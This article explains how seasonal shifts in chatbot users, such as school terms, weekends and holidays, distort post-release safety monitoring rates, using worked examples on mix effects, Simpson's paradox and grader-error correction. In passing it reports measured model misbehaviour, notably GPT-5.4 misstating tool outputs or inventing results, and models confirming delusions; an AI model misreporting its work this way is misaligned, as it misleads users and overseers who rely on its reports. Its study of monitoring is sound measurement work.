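# Seasonal changes in who uses an AI model, and how they distort safety monitoring after release

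## What do safety monitors measure after release, and why does it matter who is using the model?

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an AI model behaves, and how people use it, after its release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines it broadly as any measurement, continuous or not, made once a system is at least partly in working use. For a chatbot, this mostly means tracking a few numbers, such as how often users ask for forbidden things and how often the model misleads them. These numbers depend on both the model and who is using it, and the mix of users changes with school terms, weekends, holidays and the arrival of new users.

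Suppose a company releases a new chatbot model on 2 September. In August, with the old model, its monitoring team found that users tried to break the rules in 40 of every 100,000 conversations. By the end of September, the figure is 52. The new model may have contributed to the rise, but so may students, who use chatbots heavily and returned to school and university in the same weeks. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) puts US messages about classwork and homework at more than 460 million a week at the school-year peak and more than 180 million a week in summer. (These figures measure usage, not safety.) Most returning students want help with their work, but a few try to get around the rules. The team has to work out how much of the rise came from the new model and how much from the students, ideally before anyone decides to withdraw the model.

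### From conversations to a rate

A monitoring team samples traffic and runs it through a grader, an automatic classifier that is often a language model with written instructions. The team divides the number of items flagged by the number examined, then compares this rate with the rate from an earlier period. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for four successive ChatGPT models in the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

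Their sample held about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, company accounts, traffic from outside software and any conversation with a file attached, so the sample includes a student who types in a worksheet question but not one who uploads the worksheet. Their graders checked the last response in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to invented search results. They used the same graders before and after each release, because nobody can compare the two figures if the grader changes along with the model.

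When graders look for something rare, their mistakes can outnumber the real cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a grader catches every real case at that prevalence but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 (an invented error rate), it will flag ten real cases and about 100 harmless ones in 100,000 conversations. The measured rate then mostly reflects how many harmless conversations look suspicious, which depends on what people are talking about.

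Williams and colleagues found that a detector meant to tell test prompts from real traffic labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. They looked through these errors informally, without counting them by type, and found mostly people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. If that is right, the figure would probably rise every September, when students return to school, even if the model hadn't changed.

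Chance also limits how precisely monitors can measure rare behavior. For GPT-5.2, the graders flagged unsafe help with self-harm in 5.0 of every 100,000 responses. In a sample of about 200,000, that is ten responses, and chance alone will typically move that count by about three in either direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, gives about one case in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate the method can measure.

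### Messages, conversations, users or accounts

The choice of denominator can change a rate by a factor of ten or more. For example, a service might have 1,000 users, one of whom sends 1,000 messages a week, all attempts to get forbidden material, while the other 999 send ten harmless messages each. The misuse rate is 0.1% per user, but 9.1% per message (1,000 out of 10,990). Both figures are correct, but the per-message rate drops to zero when that one person goes on holiday.

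OpenAI's page on sensitive conversations gives real pairs of this kind. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of the users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. (These describe the state of users. They measure neither misuse nor bad behaviour by the model.)

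If the average user sends *m* messages a week, the two numbers in a pair imply that the average flagged user sends *m* × 0.01/0.07, or about *m*/7, flagged messages that week. For example, if *m* were 35, a value invented for illustration, the result would be five. The divisor of seven is rough because the published figures have only one or two significant digits. The per-user figure also depends on the length of the window, since more people will send at least one worrying message in a month than in a week.

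The same page also gives figures for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so the ratio between them is not meaningful.

As a unit of measurement, a conversation falls somewhere between a message and a user. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 0.076% of them, they found a severe potential for the model to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. Some of the worst conversations had 50 or more exchanges. Counting by conversation gives a 50-exchange conversation the same weight as a single question about a recipe, whereas counting by response would give it 50 times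 the weight.

Counting accounts is also different from counting people, because one person can open several accounts, a family can share one, and a user whose account the company closes may open another.

Per-user rates measure the share of people a problem affects, while per-message rates measure the share of the model's output it affects. The choice matters for seasonal questions because some groups send more messages per person than others. In OpenAI's analysis of homework use, people aged 18 to 21 made up around 25% of users but sent 30% of messages. If the rest of their traffic follows a similar pattern, their return in September will affect a per-message rate more than a per-user rate.

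### Four basic measures

A *misuse rate* is the share of conversations, or of users, that a grader flags as attempting something the rules forbid. It describes what users do, but the model can influence it. If a user responds to a refusal by rephrasing the request five times, the grader flags five more messages. Published misuse rates are scarce, and the figures companies do publish are closer to the numerator. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025. The next two half-yearly updates reported 1.45 million (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million (Anthropic, July 2026). More users, more misuse or stricter enforcement could each explain that rise, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

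A *refusal rate* is the share of requests that the model or a filter declines. For example, a hypothetical model that declines 900 of 100,000 requests has a refusal rate of 0.9%. Developers tend to report refusals on fixed sets of test prompts rather than on live traffic. In live traffic, the rate rises if the model becomes more cautious, or if the model stays the same and people ask for more harmful things.

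A *misbehaviour rate* is the share of responses in which the model itself does something undesired. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 misstated the output of its tools or made up results in 206.8 of every 100,000 responses (about one in 480), compared with 65.0 for GPT-5.2.

A misbehaviour rate depends on what users ask as well as on how the model responds. In another category, help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 scored 11.4 per 100,000 responses, counting all responses, including those about algebra. That rate is the share of requests that concern such crimes multiplied by the share of those requests that the model helps with. Only the second share describes the model's behaviour. A large increase in homework questions would reduce the first share, and therefore the rate, without making the model any safer.

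An *incident count* is the number of harmful events that someone has found and recorded, with no denominator. For example, Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 cases that a grader found in the traffic. In these cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and often regretted it immediately. Most incident counts depend instead on someone reporting the event or on press attention, as participants complained at the workshops behind the NIST report.

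### Why the release and the season are hard to separate

The *user mix* is the share of traffic that comes from each group of users or kind of use. It matters because rates of potential harm differ widely between groups. In Sharma and colleagues' data, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe potential for one of the harms they studied, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up roughly 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate will rise in a week when programmers are on holiday, even if the rate for each topic stays the same.

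*Seasonality* is a pattern that repeats with the calendar, by day, week, term or year. A *trend* is a longer-term change in one direction, such as steady growth in the share of users who seek personal advice. A *confound* is a second change that happens at the same time as the one being studied and also affects the outcome, so it is impossible to tell from the outcome alone which change was responsible.

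In the September case the calendar acts along two paths. It changes the users, because term begins, and it also fixes the release date, because every launch has to fall somewhere in the year. Write R(model, users) for the rate that a given model produces with a given set of users. The team has measured R(old, August) and R(new, September). The effect of the new model on September's users is

R(new, September) − R(old, September),

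and nobody has observed the second term, because the company moved everyone to the new model. Subtracting August's figure instead mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the students.

A release can also bring in new users who come to try the model. An analyst should remove their effect when asking whether the new model treats the same person worse than the old one did, but keep it when asking how much harm now occurs.

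In the OpenAI study, it is easy to confuse the effect of a new model with the effect of the season, because each model was sampled at a different time of year. The GPT-5 sample ran from 7 August to 11 November 2025, across the start of the school year. The GPT-5.1 sample ran from 12 November to 9 December, the GPT-5.2 sample from 11 December to 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 sample for two weeks in March. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 responses. The rise could reflect the change of model, the move from the end of the autumn term to Christmas and New Year, or both, and the two figures alone are not enough to tell. Williams and colleagues themselves list seasonal variation among the reasons why past traffic may not match future traffic.

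Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with a moderate or severe potential for harm rose, sharply so around June 2025, close to the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and kept rising for several months. If the release were the only cause, the share should have jumped once and then levelled off, so the change of model probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Riskier topics had also become more common, but rates rose within those topics too, so the change of topics doesn't fully explain it either.

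One of their remaining explanations is that, as models get better, fewer people rate conversations to complain about simple failures. Emotional conversations then make up a larger share of the rated ones, even if their number stays the same. The authors don't pick a cause, which seems right given this data.

### Who relies on the figures, and what a wrong reading costs

Developers use these rates to decide whether to release a model, restrict it or withdraw it. Outside evaluators would like to check them but rarely have the logs. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts of misbehaviour rates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. Regulators and the public mostly see what companies choose to publish, often a single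 total with no breakdown by type of user.

Even the people who run AI systems may lack a breakdown of their users. The NIST report draws on workshops with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and Rao and colleagues list a lack of insight into who the users are as one of the gaps. One participant wanted to know whether a system's users were children, doctors or offices, because the answer "changes the stakes". Others asked how to set a baseline and how to detect drift from it.

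In the September case, a false alarm would mean that the team blames the model for a rise in the rate that the students caused. The company might withdraw a sound model, or tighten its filters until they also block ordinary chemistry homework. Engineers would spend weeks looking for a fault that does not exist. The rate would then fall by itself at the next holiday, and the team could easily mistake the drop for proof that its fix had worked.

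Safety teams can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a real deterioration to the season. A similar documented case involves answer quality rather than safety, and ordinary fluctuation rather than seasonal change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faulty changes to the company's coding product in March and April 2026. Each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problem. The first change, which lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, stayed in place from 4 March to 7 April. Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples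 with making it possible to find and fix the faults.

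## How can a safety rate change when the model has not?

A *crude rate* is a rate over all traffic, with no adjustment for who sent it. It is an average of the rates in the separate groups of users or uses, weighted by how much traffic each group sends:

crude rate = sum over groups of (share of traffic × rate in the group).

The overall safety rate can change because user groups' shares of usage change, which is a *mix effect*, or because the rates within those groups change, which is a *within-group effect*. A monitor who tracks only the overall rate sees the sum of the two effects.

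### A worked example

The table shows a hypothetical chatbot whose conversations are for work, personal use or coursework. The usage shares are close to those that *Learning curves*, an edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, reported for Claude.ai (Anthropic, 2026). The flag rates are invented, and give the number of conversations per 10,000 that a grader flags for attempted misuse.

| Use | Share, November 2025 | Share, February 2026 | Flags per 10,000 (invented) | Share × rate, November | Share × rate, February |
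|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 46% | 46% | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Personal | 35% | 42% | 12 | 4.20 | 5.04 |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% | 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| All traffic | 100% | 100% | | **5.88** | **6.44** |

The crude misuse rate rises by 0.56, or about 10%, even though each group's rate is the same in both months. Seven percentage points of traffic moved from a group with a rate of 4 to a group with a rate of 12, and 0.07 × (12 − 4) = 0.56. If the two groups had the same rate, the move would not have changed the crude rate.

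Now suppose the company also introduced a safeguard between the two months, which discouraged some attempts at misuse and so cut the rate in every group by 5%, to 1.9, 11.4 and 3.8. February's crude rate is then 6.12, still 4% above November's. Someone who looks only at the crude rate would think the safeguard had failed, although the rate fell in all three groups. The safeguard would have to cut every group's rate by almost 9% to keep the crude rate at its November level.

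This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. It is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. The total did rise and the rate in each group did fall, but it would be a mistake to treat the rise in the total as evidence about the safeguard.

Splitting the traffic into groups helps, but the mix within each group can change too. In February, Anthropic saw more personal questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance, and a rise in signups brought in more casual users. People who ask for football scores are probably less likely to attempt misuse than the average personal user. Suppose the extra seven points of personal traffic have a flag rate of only 2, while the original 35 points keep their rate of 12 (invented numbers again). The rate for personal use then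 falls to 10.3, and the crude rate falls to 5.74, below its starting value. A monitor with only these three groups would show a 14% improvement in personal conversations, even though the only change was the added low-risk traffic.

### Four ways the calendar can move a rate

A safety rate can change when the mix of users changes, or when the same people behave differently at different times of year. A student who wants help with an essay in October might write about panic attacks during exams, and in July, with nothing to do, might spend an evening trying to get the model to write something obscene. Exam stress and free time plausibly affect how people use the model, but the size of these effects is unknown. OpenAI warns that its estimates of how many users show signs of distress may change materially as users' behaviour changes.

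Whether this counts as a mix effect depends on how the analyst defines the groups. If the groups are kinds of people, the student stays in the same group all year, and her July evening conversations raise that group's rate. If the groups are kinds of use, some of her conversations move from coursework to personal use, so the mix changes even though the users are the same. The model is the same in both cases, so a within-group effect does not prove that the model changed, even when the groups are well chosen.

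A third cause is the timing of the company's own actions. Anthropic's sample from 5 to 12 February overlapped with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and with the company's Super Bowl adverts, which brought in many first-time users. The Super Bowl takes place every February, so if the company advertised there each year, the annual wave of newcomers would look just like a natural season on a chart. A student discount before exams would have a similar effect.

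Some of the company's actions are changes that safety monitoring should detect. A stricter filter that goes live on 1 September is a real change in the safeguards, even if it coincides with the start of term. Other actions affect only the measurement. OpenAI says that it is still refining its definitions and methods, so its future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones. If a team revises its grader's instructions every January, its measured misuse rate may jump every January too. The company at least knows the dates of its own changes, unlike the dates of its users' exams.

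The fourth cause is grader error that differs between groups. It can change the measured rate even if the model, the safeguards and the true amount of misuse in every group stay the same.

### When a grader makes more mistakes on some groups

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. Together they determine what the monitor sees:

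observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

Suppose that 5 of every 10,000 conversations are real misuse attempts, in every group and every month. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.9, so it catches 4.5 of the 5 on average. It also wrongly flags 5 harmless conversations per 10,000 in coursework, where questions about poisons or explosives can look suspicious, and 1 per 10,000 elsewhere. These numbers are invented, but there is some reason to expect more false flags in coursework, because school assignments were among the things that caused errors in Williams and colleagues' detector for test prompts.

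The observed rate is then about 9.5 per 10,000 in coursework and 5.5 in everything else. The overall observed rate is about 6.3 when coursework makes up 19% of traffic and about 6.0 when it makes up 12%. Misuse appears to fall by more than 4%, but only because there are fewer homework questions for the grader to misclassify.

The drop in coursework came with a rise in the crude rate in the first example, but with a fall in this one. Both effects can happen at once and partly cancel out. If the rates of 2, 12 and 4 in the table were the true misuse rates, and this grader measured them, the observed rate would rise by about 3%, from about 7.1 to 7.3, while the true rate would rise by about 10%.

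### Correcting for the grader, and when the correction fails

If a team knows how often its grader makes mistakes, it can work backwards from the observed rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses the *specificity*, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

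The top of the fraction subtracts the false alarms, and the bottom corrects for the missed cases. To estimate the two error rates, the team needs a validation sample, a set of conversations labelled both by people and by the grader.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to an HIV survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, which gives a corrected estimate of 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. The validation study included only 32 people without HIV, too few to estimate the test's false positive rate precisely.

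The formula cannot be used if the grader's sensitivity equals its false-positive rate, because the grader then flags the same share of real cases as of harmless conversations, and the observed rate is the same whatever the true rate is. Few teams would use a grader that bad, and rare events are a more common problem.

*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) reanalyses a disputed study of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the sample and the county's population, the original researchers reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected. But in earlier trials the test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 samples known to be free of antibodies, so its false-positive rate could be high enough to account for nearly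 all 50 positives. Gelman and Carpenter's 95% interval for the infection rate, without the population adjustment, is 0 to 1.8%. They also point out that if the observed rate is below the assumed false-positive rate, the formula that corrects for test errors gives a negative infection rate.

Chatbot misuse can be far rarer than these infections. In the coursework example, most groups have a false-positive rate of 1 per 10,000. To estimate that rate to within 0.5 per 10,000 with 95% confidence, a team would have to check roughly 150,000 harmless conversations by hand. If it checked 10,000 and found no mistakes, the rate could still be as high as 3 per 10,000, which is more than half the example's true misuse rate of 5 per 10,000.

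A grader that flags nothing is also hard to correct, because with an observed rate of zero the formula gives zero or less, however many defects there are. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's ordering agent for cafés and restaurants. The agent's automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one test batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them.

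### Error rates that change with the season

For seasonal comparisons, the most important condition is that the error rates from the validation sample still hold in the month being measured. The true rate can differ between the two. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a language model that grades answers as correct or incorrect. They kept the true share of correct answers at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the validation data. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, while several other methods did not.

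Lee and colleagues assumed that the grader's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both datasets. A team that validates its grader in spring could therefore measure a real increase in misuse in summer, provided that summer's conversations are no easier or harder to grade. *From case counts to probability sampling*, which simulates a year of weekly epidemic surveillance, also says that the formula requires the test's sensitivity and specificity to stay constant.

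In the coursework example, the grader's average false-positive rate changes with the season. Suppose the team validates the grader in November on a sample of all traffic and finds an average false-positive rate of 1.76 per 10,000. The formula then correctly gives a true rate of 5. In February there is less coursework, so the average false-positive rate is only 1.48, but the team still subtracts 1.76 and gets a corrected rate of 4.7, although the true rate is still 5. The raw rate fell by more than 4% and the corrected rate by 6%, so the correction made the false trend bigger.

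Edwards and colleagues advise letting sensitivity and specificity differ between groups when the errors do. With separate error rates for coursework and everything else, the team would get 5 in both months, but it would need a large enough validation sample for each group.

A new model can also change the grader's error rates, because it writes differently. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from biology questions, which measures accuracy rather than safety. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single shared set of error rates widened that false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero by a wide margin, because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A company that validates its grader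 on the old model in August and reuses the error rates for the new one in September runs the same risk, in addition to any effect of a change in its users.

### Language-model labellers and the word "you"

The best documented case of this kind of error comes from online comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language-model labellers with human raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites, to test whether discussions become more toxic as people reply to replies. With each level of reply, the share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points in the human ratings but rose by 0.93 points in the labels from Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic.

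Haiku tends to mistake comments that address someone directly for toxic ones. Among comments that the raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without the word "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. People say "you" more often deep in a thread because they are talking to each other. Only 23% of harmless opening comments contain such a word, compared with 61% of harmless replies six or more levels down. Haiku's false positives therefore increase with depth, which looks like rising toxicity.

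To check that the word "you" itself was responsible, Yue changed it and its related forms to "they" and the matching forms in a sample of about 60,000 comments, then had Haiku label them again. About two thirds of the false rise disappeared. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made the distortion somewhat larger.

Yue also tried the standard correction for error rates, and the false rise more than doubled, from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. As in the coursework example, a grader that makes mistakes equally often everywhere shrinks any real trend, multiplying it by the grader's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. The correction divides by that difference to restore the trend to its full size. For Haiku the difference is about 0.46, so the correction slightly more than doubles any measured trend, including one that the grader's mistakes created. The same algebra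 applies to any comparison between parts of a dataset, so it holds for February and November as well as for deep and shallow replies.

High agreement between a grader and people does not rule this out. Yue calculated that a labeller with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) could still produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, depending on where its few mistakes occur. Random checks of a grader's decisions over the whole year could show excellent agreement even if its mistakes were concentrated in term time.

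Haiku's tendency to flag text containing "you" may not carry over to chatbots. In a set of conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless turns address the other party anyway, Haiku was no more likely to flag turns that contained the word. But it reported only about half of the rise in unsafe turns that human raters, asked the same question, found as conversations went on. Homework may not set off false alarms the way "you" does on news sites, but a team can check by having people label a sample of conversations from each group and comparing how often the grader flags the harmless ones.

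### When is the user mix a confound, and when is it part of the answer?

Whether to remove the effect of the user mix depends on the question. An analyst who wants to know whether the model or a safeguard changed has to remove it, because the user mix is a confound. In the worked example with the safeguard, the 5% fall in misuse in every group answers that question, and the rise in the total is irrelevant.

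An estimate of how much harm is occurring should include the effect of the user mix, because the extra flags in February come from real conversations. Removing them would be like a hospital leaving flu patients out of its winter admissions because flu is seasonal. Traffic volume matters too. If the service in the example also grew from 10 million conversations a week to 12 million, the number flagged would rise 31%, from 5,880 to 7,728, with no change in the rate for any group. Reviewers would need to plan for that increase.

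OpenAI's page on sensitive conversations has both kinds of figure. Its estimate of the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania measures how much distress there is among users, so it should change if the users do. OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in difficult mental-health conversations. This figure measures the model's behavior, and because it covers only difficult conversations, an influx of homework questions would not dilute it. The difficult conversations may differ from month to month, but a 65% fall would require a much bigger shift than the one in the table.

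Of the four causes, only grader error is a mistake whether someone wants to know if the model has changed or if it is causing harm. For example, a false alarm about a chemistry worksheet is not evidence of either.

The distinction is harder to apply when the model changes who uses it. A warmer model may attract lonely people, and a stricter one may drive people who attempt misuse to a competitor. An estimate of how much harm the release caused should include the people it attracted, but not those who came only because term had started. Both groups arrive in September, and both are counted together in the crude rate.

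A company that publishes only crude rates or only adjusted rates can mislead people without reporting anything false. It could announce a 5% improvement in its adjusted rate in a month when more of its conversations involved attempted misuse. It might also drop a safeguard that was working if it had only crude rates.

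## How much do users and uses change with the calendar?

The size of a mix effect depends on how far the user mix moves. The companies that run the models have the best evidence, because they have the logs. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, a school holiday or a weekend can shift a use's share of conversations by more than ten percentage points. This figure measures usage rather than safety, as do outside estimates of web traffic. Those estimates are easier to get, but it is much harder to tell what caused a change in them.

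### How companies count private conversations

Companies don't want their staff to read millions of private conversations, so they have a language model label each conversation in a random sample, and they publish only totals. Anthropic's system for this is called Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024). A model summarises what the user wanted in each conversation, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model gives each cluster a title, such as "checking sports scores". Clio discards clusters that come from too few users, and analysts see only titles and counts. For its Economic Index, Anthropic also has a model classify each conversation as work, personal use or coursework.

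These labels describe kinds of use rather than kinds of people, so we can't tell from a fall in coursework in July how many students have left. Some may still be using the service for other things.

### School terms

The largest published swing is in OpenAI's count of US homework messages, which is about 60% lower in summer than at its school-year peak of more than 460 million a week. The gap between an ordinary school week and a week in July is probably smaller, because the 60% is measured from the peak. OpenAI doesn't say how it identified these messages or how many it sampled. It also doesn't give the total number of US messages, which an analyst would need to calculate homework's share of traffic.

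A crude rate depends on each use's share of traffic. If coursework makes up 19% of a service's traffic during term, and then falls by 60% in summer while all other use stays the same, its share drops to about 8.6%. If other use also fell in summer, the share would drop by less.

Anthropic reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai use between November 2025 and February 2026, and it attributes some of the fall to students being on winter break. The share fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on break, but it also fell by 5 points in countries where term was under way.

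These numbers suggest that the break explains only a small part of the worldwide fall. A fall of 7 points overall is what we would expect if about 71% of traffic came from countries in term, since 0.71 × 5 + 0.29 × 12 is about 7. If the 5-point fall would have happened everywhere anyway, the break added another 7 points in the countries that had one. Those countries send about 29% of the traffic, so the break accounts for around 2 of the 7 points worldwide. (This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, and it assumes that each country's share of traffic stayed the same.)

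The other 5 points must come from something else. The new casual users could explain them, but some of the difference could also be seasonal, because students may have more homework in one month than the other even though early February and November are both in term.

With only one week of data per season, these explanations are hard to separate, because the new model, the newcomers from the Super Bowl adverts and the winter break all affected the same few days in February. The data also can't show whether each week was typical of its season.

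Tax questions show how much the choice of week can matter. For a report in June 2026, Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling, which takes a slice of conversations every day and can follow usage hour by hour. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. Assuming equal traffic each day, tax questions would have been at least three times as common in a sample from 9 to 15 April as in May, even if the first five days only matched the May average: (5 × 1 + 2 × 8) / 7 = 3. A sample from 16 to 22 April would have missed the peak.

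Microsoft's *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer series of Copilot chatbot conversations, sampled at about 144,000 a day from 7 January to 25 September 2025, or 37.5 million in all. In summer, some school subjects, including science and language learning, became less common relative to other topics, while entertainment became more common. The seasonal change across all Copilot users is probably larger, because the sample excludes people signed in with a school or company account.

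Costa-Gomes and colleagues rank topics from 1 (most common) to 30 (least common), and these ranks can't be converted into a user mix. If the topics in third to eighth place each had about 4% of conversations (an invented figure), science could fall five places by losing half a percentage point. A topic far ahead of the rest could lose a third of its share and still be first.

The fixed daily sample also hides changes in volume. Sunday and Tuesday each contribute about 144,000 conversations, even if Sunday is quieter. The sample can show what share of Sunday's conversations were about games, but not whether people had fewer conversations that day. A monthly average of the sample therefore gives quiet days more weight than they have in real traffic.

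The series also includes each month only once. Programming was much more common in January than in September, while society, culture and history became more common over the same period. Costa-Gomes and colleagues think that less technical people joined and that existing users found more things to do with Copilot. This is plausible, but some of the difference could be seasonal, and checking that would require data from at least a second January.

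None of these studies follows the same people through the year. Ammari and colleagues (2025) at Rutgers University came closer by collecting undergraduates' own ChatGPT logs. According to Futurism, they studied about 10,000 prompts and found that use closely followed the academic calendar, with very little during spring break and summer. This suggests that the students mostly stopped using ChatGPT in the holidays rather than switching to other topics. But the sample is small (Microsoft collects 10,000 conversations in under two hours), and a few undergraduates may not be typical of schoolchildren or of students in other countries.

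### Weekends, nights and fixed dates

Weekends change the mix of uses about as much as school holidays do. In Anthropic's continuous data, personal use makes up around 35% of chat conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. These figures include Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks. At weekends, people ask less about business correspondence, marketing copy and slide decks, and more about emotional support, medical questions and investments. The shift is biggest in high-income countries.

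The earlier worked example used invented misuse rates of 12 flags per 10,000 conversations for personal use and 2 for work. At those rates, moving 14 percentage points of traffic from work to personal use adds 1.4 flags per 10,000 to the crude rate, two and a half times the rise between November and February in that example.

Comparing full weeks avoids most of this problem, because every week has one weekend. Shorter comparisons can be very misleading. If a company launches a model on a Friday and compares the first three days with the three days before, only the new model's data include a weekend.

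The share of personal use can rise even if the number of personal conversations stays the same. With a constant number each day, the share would rise from 35% to 49% if all other use fell by about 44%. Anthropic published only shares here, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from more personal use and how much from less of everything else. This matters to a team deciding how many reviewers to schedule on a Sunday. If personal use stayed constant and other use fell, the crude misuse rate would go up, but the number of flagged conversations would go down.

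Weekend changes also appear when each product is examined separately. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, personal use similarly rises at weekends, though from a lower base. Its users do less backend design and debugging then, and more work on AI agents, automated trading and games. Work-related conversations change too, with a larger share involving tasks from highly paid occupations on nights and weekends. A monitor that only separates work from personal use would miss this change within work.

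Copilot use follows such a regular weekly pattern that Costa-Gomes and colleagues could tell weekdays from weekends in August by comparing two topics. Programming ranked above games from Monday to Friday and below games at the weekend.

OpenAI found that US messages about homework climb on Sunday evenings, before school starts again. Many computer systems divide traffic into days by Greenwich time. In winter, midnight in Greenwich is 7 p.m. in New York, so these systems would count most of New York's Sunday evening homework messages as Monday's.

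Use also varies strongly within the day. Claude users ask for news most often at 7 a.m. local time and for advice about sleep at around 5 a.m. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On Copilot, religion and philosophy rank higher among topics overnight. A company that tests a new safeguard only during office hours would therefore test it on an unrepresentative set of conversations.

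Some uses seem to depend much less on the calendar. Health and fitness was the top topic on Copilot's mobile app at every hour and in every month of the study. Over the nine months, 11 combinations of topic and task appeared in the monthly top ten on phones, compared with 20 on desktop computers. A monitoring team may therefore need a different seasonal baseline for each device, although a topic's share of use can change even when its rank stays the same.

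Other peaks fall on known dates, like the tax deadline. Copilot conversations about personal growth became more common before Valentine's Day, and those about relationships jumped on the day itself. A team can mark such dates in advance, but exam weeks are much harder to anticipate because they vary between universities.

### Did ChatGPT use halve in the summer of 2025?

Few people can see company logs, so journalists have looked for seasonal patterns in public data. In August 2025, Futurism reported that ChatGPT use fell steeply at the end of the US school year. It used figures from OpenRouter, which measures traffic in tokens, pieces of text about four characters long. Daily traffic peaked at 97.4 billion tokens on 27 May, and its average fell from 79.6 billion in May to 36.7 billion in June. Giles (2025) repeated the figures in *ChatGPT use is picking up again*. Traffic reached 78.3 billion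 tokens on 18 September, which TechRadar's *ChatGPT registers huge surge in traffic as schools (and classes) resume* attributed to returning students.

However, OpenRouter's figures cover only the requests it passes from developers, their apps and some individual users to hundreds of models from many companies. Those models include OpenAI's, but the figures leave out ChatGPT itself, so a student who types a question at chatgpt.com doesn't appear in the data.

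OpenRouter's users also seem quite different from typical students. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found a lot of coding and creative roleplay, and more than half of usage came from outside the United States. The study's topic labels could not have provided a proper test of the homework theory. OpenRouter labels only about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who agreed to it, and the labels in the study start in May 2025, so there is no earlier term for comparison.

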